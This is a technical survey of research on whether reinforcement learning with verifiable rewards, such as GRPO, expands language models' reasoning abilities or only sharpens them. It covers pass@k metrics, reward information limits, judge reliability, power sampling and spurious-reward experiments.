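The dot product measures how similarly the probabilities of the two answers depend on the parameters. If it is positive, reinforcing the first answer also makes the second more likely, even if the model has never written the second. If it is negative, the second becomes less likely, and if it is zero, the second's probability doesn't change.

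Suppose a long calculation requires the model to carry a digit six times, and the model carries correctly one time in ten. It will get the calculation right once in a million attempts, so GRPO would learn practically nothing from that question alone. But the training set may also contain short calculations with a single carry. A group of 64 rollouts on one of those almost always includes a success. If practice on them raises the accuracy of carrying to 99%, the model will get the long calculation right 94% of the time, even though it never did so in training.

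Mroueh's own experiment depended on this kind of transfer. The formula treats each question separately, but the model's score rose from 21% to 37.5% on test questions it had not practised, so all of that improvement came through shared parameters. The model may have improved partly by presenting its answers better rather than by doing better arithmetic, since an average score doesn't distinguish the two.

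Transfer was also limited in that experiment. Mroueh tracked a few test questions, and those with no initial successes hardly improved. This agrees with the prediction that a success rate of zero stays at zero, but it is weak evidence. A model could fail a question fifty times and still have a true success rate of up to 6% on it, and the training run sampled at a temperature of 0.1, which makes unusual answers even rarer.

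The sampling barrier therefore applies strictly only to a question that shares nothing useful with easier ones. Foster and colleagues' worst case has no easier questions. If it did, the rewards from those questions might guide training to the right parameters without a blind search. No general theorem predicts how much training on one real mathematics problem will help with another, because that depends on what the network has already learned.

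### How much information a reward carries

Another approach is to count information. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a verifier accepts a rollout with probability $p$, its verdict carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. An expected verdict carries little information, so the amount falls quickly as success becomes rare.

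| Chance that one rollout succeeds | Chance that a group of 64 includes a success | Average information per verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | almost 100% | 1 bit |
| 10% | 99.9% | 0.47 bits |
| 1% | 47% | 0.08 bits |
| 0.1% | 6% | 0.01 bits |
| One in a million | 0.006% | 0.00002 bits |

In September 2025, *LoRA Without Regret*, from the company Thinking Machines, applied this reasoning to language models. It explains that the basic update multiplies $\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$ by the advantage. The first factor depends only on the model and the rollout, which both exist before the verifier scores the rollout, so the update can carry information about the score only through the advantage. With a 0/1 reward, that is at most about one bit per rollout, however long the rollout is. In GRPO each advantage depends on the whole group's rewards, but a group of 64 rollouts still has only 64 rewards and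 so provides at most 64 bits.

R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts could then have supplied at most 5.3 million bits, or about 0.66 megabytes. A leading model learns from tens of trillions of tokens in pretraining. Thinking Machines estimates that memorising such text takes around one bit per token, so pretraining offers at least a million times as much information.

Thinking Machines tested a consequence of this calculation, that reinforcement learning should need few trainable parameters. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, freezes a model's original parameters and trains a much smaller set of added ones. One experiment trained the pretrained-only model Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 rollouts each. At no more than one bit per rollout, the rewards carried at most about 320,000 bits. The smallest version of LoRA adds about 3 million parameters to this model, which should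 be more than enough to store that information. Training only those parameters worked as well as training all 8 billion. In a larger experiment with another pretrained model, both methods also led to backtracking and self-checking.

These results fit the calculation but don't prove it. They show that a small change to the parameters was enough for the improvement, which might be true for other reasons. Thinking Machines also says the limit may apply only to policy gradient methods, the family that includes PPO and GRPO. An algorithm that trained the model to predict what it will observe, as well as to earn rewards, would get more information from each rollout.

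*bits per sample*, a post on Dwarkesh's website, uses the same idea to argue that reinforcement learning is inefficient because each rollout takes a lot of computation and, for most of training, yields far less information than a supervised example. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) describes first accepting this argument and then having to explain why reinforcement learning kept working so well.

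Part of the answer may be that the number of bits doesn't determine how useful they are. A single bit can specify whether a model should substitute its solution back into an equation, and that habit may improve thousands of later answers. A complete procedure can also be short. A program for long multiplication fits in a few hundred characters, or a few thousand bits. A limit of 5.3 million bits therefore leaves plenty of room for new procedures, provided that training can find them, but it is much more restrictive for facts.

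### Facts and procedures

A random six-digit code contains about 20 bits of information, since there are a million possibilities. One sentence in a training example can give the whole code. With only a right-or-wrong reward, a learner that never repeats a guess needs about 500,000 attempts on average. A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of wrong guesses and may repeat them, so it needs about a million attempts to find the code once.

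Neither cleverness nor practice on other codes helps with guessing a random code. *Verification with Transfer* (2026) measures how much other tasks can reveal about a particular answer. When there are no related tasks, no method with $n$ checks can do better than trying the best list of $n+1$ answers, with the last one unchecked. For the six-digit code, 1,000 checks give about a 0.1% chance of success.

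More detailed feedback would make the search easy. If the verifier marked each digit right or wrong, the model could find each one in about ten guesses, just as in the task with six stages. But even if the code was absent from the pretraining data, reinforcement learning would only have copied it into the model from the verifier, where somebody had stored it beforehand.

A model may be able to work out a procedure, unlike a random fact. The rules of arithmetic determine that 17 × 24 is 408, so a model that has learned the rules already has the necessary information, even if it can't yet use it reliably. Similarly, the rules of Go fit on a page and in principle determine the best move in every position, but AlphaGo Zero needed millions of practice games to play well. Through those games, it computed some of the rules' consequences without gaining any new facts about the rules themselves.

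For each kind of task, then, we can ask what the verifier already contains and where the rest comes from.

| Task | What the verifier contains | Where the rest comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Guess a random code | The code | Nothing else is needed |
| Solve a mathematics problem with a known answer | The final number | The model computes a method |
| Write a program that passes tests | Examples of correct behaviour | The model computes the program |
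| Prove an open conjecture in a formal language | The rules of valid proof | The model computes the proof |
| Find a material that withstands a given load | A rule for reading the measurement | The environment determines the result |

A verifier that stores a known answer, such as 408, holds about ten bits of information about the answer but none of the working. If the model discovers a better method of multiplication while trying to match that number, the method comes from the model's own computation, and the reward only helps to select it. A proof checker can approve a proof that nobody knew in advance.

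Measurements, such as a strength test on a new alloy, can add facts that the training data don't determine, but GRPO makes limited use of them. If the reward records only whether the alloy passed, the update gets at most one bit from the test, even when the laboratory reports an exact strength.

Some training methods have no outside source of reward. Yang and colleagues describe rewards based on the model's own confidence or on agreement among its sampled answers. Rewarding agreement works like the vote among chess players and has the same weakness, because training reinforces any mistake that most of the samples share.

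## How can one tell whether a model has gained a new ability?

Researchers usually give the base model and the trained model many attempts at each problem, because an accuracy score can't distinguish a new ability from greater reliability.

### Pass@k

Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its pass@k on that problem is $1-(1-p)^k$. Nobody knows $p$ exactly, so researchers estimate pass@k from samples. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the estimator that later work generally uses. They sample $n$ answers to a problem, where $n$ is at least $k$, count the $c$ correct ones and compute

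$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of $k$ answers that contain no correct one. With 10 answers, of which one is correct, there are 252 ways to choose five, and 126 of them leave out the correct answer. The estimate of pass@5 is therefore $1 - 126/252 = 0.5$.

Substituting $c/n$ for $p$ is simpler but gives an estimate that is too low on average. If the true success rate is 10%, the true pass@5 is 0.41. Over many batches of 10 answers, the simpler method averages 0.35, while the estimator above averages 0.41.

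The pass@k curves of a base model and its trained version often cross. For example, suppose a test has two problems, A and B. The base model solves each of them one time in ten. The trained model solves A nine times in ten but never solves B.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 0.999 | 0.50 |

A researcher who stopped at four attempts would prefer the trained model, while one who continued to 64 would conclude that training had destroyed an ability. Both would be right, because the trained model is better for someone who wants one answer but can no longer solve B.

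### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Every answer in the AIME competition is a whole number from 0 to 999. Random guessing would solve a problem one time in a thousand, which gives a pass@64 of 6% but a pass@1,024 of 64%. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) argues that on problems with numeric answers, pass@k increasingly reflects chance as $k$ grows. It proposes Cover@τ, which counts a problem as solved only if the model's success rate reaches a threshold τ. With a threshold of 50%, the base model in the example scores 0 and the trained model scores 0.5. But a threshold that removes lucky guesses also removes rare, genuine solutions, so Cover@τ can't show whether an ability is new.

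Guessing is much less of a problem in programming, where an answer must pass a set of tests. For mathematics, Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning by hand on problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME 2024, it had one for five of six, excluding an unclear case. Luck therefore doesn't explain most of these rare successes, although the AIME sample is tiny.

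In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to do this reading on a large scale. Their measure, CoT-pass@k, counts an answer only if both the final result and the written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), are correct. The estimator is the same, except that $c$ is the number of answers that pass both checks.

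One study compared Qwen2.5-32B, which had only been pretrained, with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after reinforcement learning on 17,000 mathematics problems. It measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts reaches the right answer, and CoT-pass@k, which also requires that attempt's reasoning to be correct. An 8-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, judged the reasoning in each solution three times. On AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, the base model caught up with the trained model on pass@k as $k$ grew, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-pass@k at every $k$ up to 1,024. The effect was weaker on two easier benchmarks, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, which contains many physics problems.

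The base model reached some right answers through wrong reasoning. In one AIME 2024 problem, it assumed that a rhombus was a square and put the centre of the figure in the wrong place, but still arrived at the correct answer, 480. In another, on colourings of an octagon, it counted 20, 40 and 46 for three cases where the true counts are 28, 56 and 22. Both sets add up to 106, so the final answer was right. Errors rarely cancel exactly by chance, so the model may have partly remembered the answer from its training data.

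Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding the final answer can improve the reasoning. If sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does, GRPO gives it a higher advantage on average. For example, if half the rollouts use sound reasoning, and sound reasoning succeeds 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 10%, the average advantages are +0.8 and −0.8. This difference disappears once every rollout has the right answer. In the published version of the paper, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeated the training and looked at questions that the model had come to answer correctly almost every time. After 400 steps, the judge approved the reasoning behind only about 70% of the right answers to a typical such question.

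### Can the judge be trusted?

Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested the judge by planting errors in 720 correct solutions. They also tested two larger judges. The table shows how often each judge accepted a solution.

| Change to the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | The original judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number altered midway through | 93% | 98% | 92% |
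| Last quarter of the reasoning deleted | about 85% | about 92% | about 87% |
| Only the final answer altered | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| The same wrong answer used throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

The altered number made no measurable difference to any judge. The two larger judges usually rejected a wrong final answer, but they accepted it more often when the reasoning contained the same wrong number. The original judge accepted most wrong answers either way.

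One wrong number in a long solution is a small flaw, and Taşaltı and colleagues did not check by hand whether later steps depended on it. The judges may do better with gross mistakes such as the square rhombus. Wen and colleagues inspected problems where the judge had rejected all of a model's right answers, and they agreed with the rejections. But the planted errors suggest that wrongful approvals are the bigger danger, and these could favour a trained model whose flawed reasoning looks more polished. Having the judge read each solution three times helps little if it misses the same errors each time.

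The gap between CoT-pass@k and pass@k is also smaller for newer models. Taşaltı and colleagues found that CoT-pass@k was on average 19.7 points lower than pass@64 for Qwen2.5 models, but only 4.1 points lower for Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models. Newer models may reason better, or their mistakes may be harder for a judge to spot. *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) describes a measure with a similar weakness, because it relies on GPT-4o to translate each solution into formal logic and classify the errors.

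A second experiment by Wen and colleagues relies less on the judge. They fine-tuned copies of the base model on reasoning from different stages of the reinforcement learning. Reasoning from later stages produced better models, and this was generally true even when the judge had found errors in it. A copy fine-tuned on the final model's reasoning nearly matched that model's single-attempt accuracy on AIME. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning improved the reasoning, but the base model might still have been able to write some of it on rare occasions.

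### Unequal test conditions

The best temperature depends on the number of attempts. For one model, Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 was best for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100, because varied answers help when only one has to be right. Reinforcement learning usually makes answers less varied, so using the same temperature for the base and trained models can put the trained one at a disadvantage at large $k$. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. This helped slightly, but the trained model still did worse than the base model at large $k$.

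The prompt can put the base model at a disadvantage. Liu and colleagues found that R1-Zero's template alone lowered one small Qwen model's score by about 25 points. Yue and colleagues gave both models the prompt from the reinforcement learning stage, without worked examples, and only the trained model had been trained with it. If the base model still catches up, the case for sharpening is stronger, but if it doesn't, the prompt may be the reason.

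A limit on answer length tends to lower the trained model's score, because that model often writes longer answers. Taşaltı and colleagues tested two recent models on the 30 problems of AIME 2026 and raised the limit from 16,384 tokens to 65,536. Pass@64 rose from 40% to 96.7% without further training. Each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

If the pretraining data contains the test questions, a base model may produce a memorised answer within a few hundred attempts, which makes it look as if reinforcement learning added nothing. Reinforcement learning can also make a memorised answer more frequent, which looks like better reasoning. Wen and colleagues found a larger gap in CoT-pass@k between the base and trained models on AIME 2025, which appeared after the base model's data cutoff, than on AIME 2024. Even new competition problems can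 soon enter training data, since copies of AIME problems appear in public datasets within days.

### Gains hidden by an average

Suppose the earlier test had a third problem, C, which the base model never solves and the trained model solves half the time. At 64 attempts, both models score about 0.67. This average does not show that the trained model has lost B and gained C.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* why losses in pass@256 tend to outweigh gains. If a model solves a problem one time in eight, its pass@256 is practically 1. Training that raises the success rate to seven in eight adds almost nothing to pass@256, but the same updates can make rare solutions to other problems disappear. Pass@256 has much room to improve only on problems that the model almost never solves.

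In one experiment, researchers trained the pretrained model Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs on the MATH training set. Between the fifth and the last epoch, average pass@1 on two other benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Yet some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, while a larger number became unsolvable.

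A fall in average pass@256 therefore doesn't rule out new abilities. But by chance, some problems will seem to become solvable. If a model's true success rate on a problem is one in 500, it has a 60% chance of failing all of its first 256 attempts and a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256. Giving the base model a second batch of attempts would show how many such changes occur without training.

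### The perplexity test

Another method takes an answer from the trained model and calculates how well the base model would have predicted it. For an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens to question $x$, the base model's perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_{\text{base}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right).$$

A perplexity of 1 means that the base model gave every token a probability of 100%. A perplexity of 2 means that its uncertainty was, on average, equal to that of a choice between two equally likely tokens.

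Yue and colleagues measured perplexity on answers to two AIME 2024 problems, with 16 answers to each from the base Qwen2.5-7B model and 16 from a version trained with reinforcement learning. The base model's perplexity on the trained model's answers was similar to its perplexity on the most predictable of its own answers. They concluded that the base model was already likely to write such answers.

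Perplexity is an average over tokens, so an answer can have low perplexity under the base model even if it includes a decisive step that the model would almost never take. Suppose an answer has 1,000 tokens, and the base model gives 999 of them a probability of 90% and the remaining one a probability of one in a million. The perplexity is 1.13, compared with 1.11 if every token had a probability of 90%. On reaching that one token's position, the base model would produce it only once in a million attempts on average, and it might never do so under the common sampling setting that drops unlikely tokens.

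The unlikely token might be the start of "50² − 3²" in a solution to 47 × 53. Once those symbols are written, the rest is routine arithmetic. The perplexity calculation gives the base model all the earlier tokens at each point, so it measures how well the model can follow a solution, not how often it would find one. High perplexity wouldn't prove that an ability was new either, since an old method in an unfamiliar layout or language would also be hard to predict. A more informative test is to find the least likely tokens, restart the base model just before them and count how often it continues with the same idea.

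### What a convincing test needs

To show that training added an ability, researchers should choose the problems, the number of attempts and the standard for success before they see any results. The problems should be newer than the pretraining data or come from a generator the researchers control. The base model should get enough tokens to finish its answers, and it should be tested with the prompt and temperature that work best for it on a separate set of problems.

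Evaluators should then compare the two models on each problem separately. Suppose the base model fails all 8,192 attempts at a problem, and the trained model solves it in 30 of 100 attempts. By Wu and colleagues' calculation, the base model's true success rate is probably below 0.037%. The trained model's is probably above 20%, so training has probably made success more than 500 times as likely. A difference that large counts as boundary expansion at 8,192 attempts.

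Finally, researchers have to check that the trained model's solutions are sound. Only a few problems are likely to show such a large difference, so people can read those solutions. If the model writes them in a formal language, a proof checker can verify them instead. If an automated judge checks them, researchers should first measure how often it catches planted errors.

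## What is the evidence that reinforcement learning only sharpens existing ability?

The first evidence came from Shao and colleagues, who introduced GRPO. They sampled many answers to GSM8K and MATH problems from their 7-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning. They scored the answers by pass@k and by majority voting, which counts a problem as solved only if the most common answer is correct. GRPO raised the majority-vote score but not pass@k.

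Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a problem in 30% of its attempts and one particular wrong answer in 35%. Majority voting over many attempts will usually select the wrong answer. If training raises the correct answer to 45% and lowers the wrong one to 25%, voting will usually select the correct answer instead. But pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts is correct, was already 99.7% before training, so it can hardly improve.

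Shao and colleagues concluded that GRPO had probably made the model more likely to produce correct answers that it already sometimes gave, and had not improved its "fundamental capabilities". They suspected this was partly because all the training questions came from the model's instruction-tuning data, and plain sampling produced rollouts close to what the model usually wrote. They planned to try unfamiliar questions and tree search, which explores several partial solutions at once. Their finding is also limited to one instruction-tuned model and two benchmarks.

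### Curves that cross

In April 2025, Yue and colleagues tested whether the same pattern held more widely. Their paper was a runner-up for the best paper award at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. In the main comparison, they tested models trained with reinforcement learning against their base models. Other groups had trained the mathematics and code models, and Yue and colleagues trained the model for questions about images.

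| Task | Base model | Reinforcement learning | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5 (7B, 14B and 32B) and Llama-3.1-8B, pretrained only | GRPO on the GSM8K and MATH training questions | Six benchmarks, from GSM8K to AIME 2024 |
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-32B, pretrained only | Oat-Zero and DAPO | AIME 2024 |
| Code | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, instruction-tuned | 832 steps on 12,000 programming problems | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
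| Code | A 14B Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | DeepCoder | LiveCodeBench |
| Questions about images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, instruction-tuned | Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems | MathVista, MathVision |

Each model answered every problem 128 times on most of the mathematics benchmarks and 1,024 times on the hardest. With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better than the base models. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, the 32B base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the Oat-Zero and DAPO models initially led by nearly 30 points but eventually lost that lead. Code and image questions followed the same pattern. Luck is unlikely to explain the code results, because a program has to pass a full set of tests.

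Yue and colleagues also listed which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a stretch of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, the instruction-tuned base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had missed. These differences are small enough that a second batch of samples might change some of them, but in both cases the trained model lost four problems and gained at most one.

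On Minerva, training increased the number of problems the 7B model solved almost every time and reduced the number it solved 10% or 20% of the time. It also increased the number the model never solved. The improvement in average accuracy therefore came from problems the base model already solved occasionally.

### The effect of longer training

Yue and colleagues also tested one model at several points during training, which shows when the losses occurred. They applied GRPO to the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B, using 2,000 competition problems from the Omni-MATH collection. They tested it on 821 others from the collection and on MATH500, a 500-problem sample of the MATH benchmark.

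| Training steps | Practised problems, pass@1 | Practised problems, pass@256 | Held-out problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% | 95.4% |

Each step used 128 questions, so 450 steps took the model through the training set about 29 times. The first 150 steps raised single-attempt accuracy on held-out problems by 15 points and lowered pass@256 by less than one point. The next 300 steps raised single-attempt accuracy by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the held-out ones, and held-out pass@256 fell by more than 4 points. Most of the fall in pass@256 therefore happened while the model repeated familiar questions with little further gain on held-out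 ones, much as in Chen, Zheng and colleagues' experiment on overtraining. Pass@256 never rose more than a point above the base model's.

The choice of algorithm made little difference. Yue and colleagues compared GRPO, PPO, DAPO and three related methods on the same problems, and measured how far each one's pass@1 fell short of the base model's pass@256. They report a shortfall of 42.6 to 43.9 points on held-out problems, although the scores in their table give 41.0 to 45.3. Either way, with every algorithm, the trained model usually failed on its first attempt at many problems that the base model could solve within 256 attempts.

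In the same comparison, pass@256 on held-out problems ranged from 67.0% to 69.7% after training, compared with 69.1% for the base model. On MATH500, all six trained models scored slightly higher than the base model. The trained models therefore roughly matched the base model, whereas in the main comparison they did clearly worse at large $k$. Neither result suggests that training substantially expanded the model's abilities.

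Two changes to GRPO also failed to keep the trained model ahead of the base model. In a run of only 220 steps, using 32 rollouts per question instead of 8 improved pass@k slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse. This is surprising, because the penalty should keep the trained model close to the base model, whose answers are more varied.

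### Why training can lose correct solutions

A simple calculation shows how training can make a correct solution rarer. Suppose a model solves 47 × 53 by long multiplication in 20% of its attempts and by computing 50² − 3² in 1%. In the other 79% it gives many different wrong answers. Treat each possible answer as having its own adjustable score $z_i$, which a softmax turns into a probability $\pi_i$. If $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$ and $J$ is the average reward, the gradient for each score is

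$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i} = \pi_i\,(r_i - J).$$

Here $J$ is 0.21. The gradient is 0.158 for long multiplication and 0.0079 for the trick, so the score for long multiplication rises 20 times as fast. Probabilities must add up to 1, and the trick's score rises too slowly to keep its share, so its probability falls slightly even though the verifier accepts every answer that uses it.

The best policy under a KL penalty would preserve the original ratio between long multiplication and the difference-of-squares trick. With a weak penalty or none, training may stop long before it restores that ratio. Losing the trick does no harm on 47 × 53, since long multiplication works. But the model uses the same parameters for 100,000,003 × 99,999,997, where long multiplication has many steps that can go wrong and the trick gives 10¹⁶ − 9 at once. A habit that earns rewards on most questions can therefore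 make a few others practically unsolvable.

In *AGPO*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) treat the narrowing as established and attribute it to this imbalance. Their algorithm adds a fixed extra penalty to every wrong answer and gives correct answers less weight when most answers in the group are correct. They report higher accuracy and higher pass@k at large $k$ on five mathematics benchmarks. If these results hold up, the narrowing is a correctable fault of particular algorithms. But preserving the base model's range is a smaller achievement than extending it, and Xu and colleagues accept that the correct solutions were already in the base model.

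Yue and colleagues offer a broader explanation for the lack of new solutions. There are so many possible texts that a model could never find correct answers by writing at random, so it has to rely on habits from pretraining. Rollouts that depart from those habits are usually nonsense and earn no reward, which keeps the search within them. This explanation agrees with the theoretical sampling barrier, but it leaves out what a model might learn from easier questions.

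### Distillation as a comparison

Yue and colleagues also tested a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on answers from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. The fine-tuned model's pass@k was well above the base model's at every number of attempts they tested, whereas the Oat-Zero version of the same base model lost its lead as the number of attempts increased.

The comparison with distillation shows that pass@k can detect when a model becomes able to solve a wider range of problems. If reinforcement learning had widened the range as much as distillation did, the same test should have detected it.

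This comparison doesn't show that distillation is better at creating abilities, because the small distilled model learned its new patterns from DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek had trained partly by reinforcement learning. Finding out where those patterns came from would require running the same test on R1 and its base model. The two small models also came from different developers, who used different questions and amounts of training, so the gap between them reflects more than the choice of method.

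### How far these results reach

The paper covers openly released models with up to 32 billion parameters. The longest training run whose length it states lasted 832 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero. Yue and colleagues explicitly leave open whether much more training could take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. In their NeurIPS presentation, they added models with 72 billion parameters and a preliminary experiment with Magistral-medium, a stronger reasoning model from Mistral. They report that the conclusion held for these models too.

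Their strongest statement is that all the reasoning paths of the trained models already exist in the base models. The evidence for this is much more limited than the pass@k results. They measured perplexity on answers to only two AIME problems and read the reasoning by hand for at most a few dozen problems. In the presentation, they make a weaker claim, that reinforcement learning "rarely" expands the boundary and that very few problems are solvable only after training. The LiveCodeBench list, with its one extra problem, fits the weaker claim better.

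### Better sampling without training

If reinforcement learning only sharpens a model, a better way of sampling from the base model should give similar results without any training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this by raising the probability of each complete answer to a power $\alpha$ and rescaling:

$$p_\alpha(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'}\pi(y'\mid x)^\alpha}.$$

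The method sets $\alpha$ to 4, so an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. It uses only the base model's probabilities, with no verifier or example solutions.

Sampling at a low temperature does something similar, but it sharpens the probabilities one token at a time, without accounting for the solutions each token leads to. Suppose that under ordinary sampling, a model starts a solution with opening A 40% of the time and opening B 60% of the time. A always leads to the same solution, while B leads to three different solutions, each with an overall probability of 20%. Sampling at a temperature of 1/4 sharpens the 40% and 60% totals, so the model chooses A only 16% of the time. Power sampling sharpens the probabilities of complete solutions, so the model chooses A 84% of the time.

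No program can add up the probabilities of all possible answers, so Karan and Du approximate the result.

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens.
2. The program picks a random point in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there to the end of the block.
3. The program keeps the new version $y'$ in place of the old version $y$ with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\;\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)^\alpha\,q(y\mid y')}{\pi(y\mid x)^\alpha\,q(y'\mid y)}\right\},$$

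where $q(y'\mid y)$ is the chance that the rewriting step turns $y$ into $y'$.

4. After ten such attempts, the model goes on to the next block.

Karan and Du compared this procedure with GRPO training on the MATH questions, using two pretrained Qwen models and an instruction-tuned Phi model from Microsoft. HumanEval is a set of programming problems, so it tests the trained models outside the subject of their GRPO training.

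| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
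| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

On MATH500, power sampling recovered about 87% of GRPO's improvement for each Qwen model. Lowering the temperature alone recovered 67% for one and 54% for the other, so changing one setting could produce much of the apparent effect of training on these models. The Phi results are much weaker evidence about GRPO in general, because that training run barely improved mathematics and made programming worse.

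Power sampling also kept more variety. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it beat the GRPO model whenever $k$ was greater than 1 and matched the base model at large $k$. But it needs almost nine times as many tokens for every answer, whereas GRPO training is done only once. Some later methods distribute the sampling computation differently. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026), for instance, uses entropy to guide power sampling.

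The experiment did not test the hardest cases. Yue and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B already solved 96.2% of MATH500 problems within 256 attempts, so that benchmark leaves almost no room for a new ability to appear. Power sampling also works only if the base model assigns higher probability to correct solutions than to wrong ones. If its most likely answer to a problem is wrong, raising probabilities to a power makes that error more common. A verifier could still reward the rarer correct answer, so a fair test would concentrate on such problems.

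### Gains from random rewards

The oddest results came from rewards that contained no useful information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), a different group from the *DeepSeekMath* team, trained the pretrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with several kinds of deliberately poor reward. The first version of their paper reports these gains on MATH-500 (also written MATH500).

| What earned a reward | Gain in accuracy |
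|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 points |
| The correct answer, with only one training question | 26.0 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| Chance alone | 21.4 points |
| The right format | 13.8 points |

A random reward carries no information about which answers are correct, so the improvement in score must have had another source, most obviously the model itself. It is less clear how training brought the improvement out, because over many rollouts random rewards raise the probability of each answer as often as they lower it, and these changes should cancel.

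*Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect to clipping. With the usual limits, a token whose starting probability is 90% can never reach its upper limit of 108%, but it can fall below its lower limit of 72%. Clipping therefore blocks some decreases in the probability of such common tokens but no increases. On average, this strengthens the model's existing habits. Qwen2.5-Math often writes its reasoning in the style of code, and Shao, Li and colleagues argue that strengthening this habit raised its accuracy.

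The gains did not carry over well to other models or to a newer test. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, reports that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and that the Qwen gains largely vanished on AIME 2025. Qwen may have seen the older test questions in pretraining, a problem known as contamination. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards produced stable gains.

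*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and found that random rewards helped the pretrained Qwen model on MATH-500 but did little for Llama or harmed it. The instruction-tuned version of the same Qwen model gained only slightly. The pretrained models also scored much worse with Qwen's official chat template, so their accuracy at the start of training was probably an underestimate. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise the same concern about several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*. They argue that a trained model should at least beat a well-prompted base model, since prompting requires no training.

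Karan and Du's results strengthen this objection. Lowering the temperature raised the same Qwen model's MATH500 score by 19.4 points without training, close to the 21.4-point gain from training with random rewards. Random-reward training might have done little more than make the model give its most likely answers more consistently. But the two experiments may have used different test conditions, so the match could be a coincidence.

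Contamination may not fully explain the gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that its training questions do not appear among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. This addresses contamination of the training questions, but the MATH-500 figures concern contamination of the test. *Checking the Checkers* describes a third explanation, in which the effect depends on how strong the model is. Supporters of this explanation calculate that the clipping bias is too small to account for the gains, and they find gains in models outside the Qwen family. The studies used different prompts, clipping and models, and *Checking the Checkers* describes the question as open.

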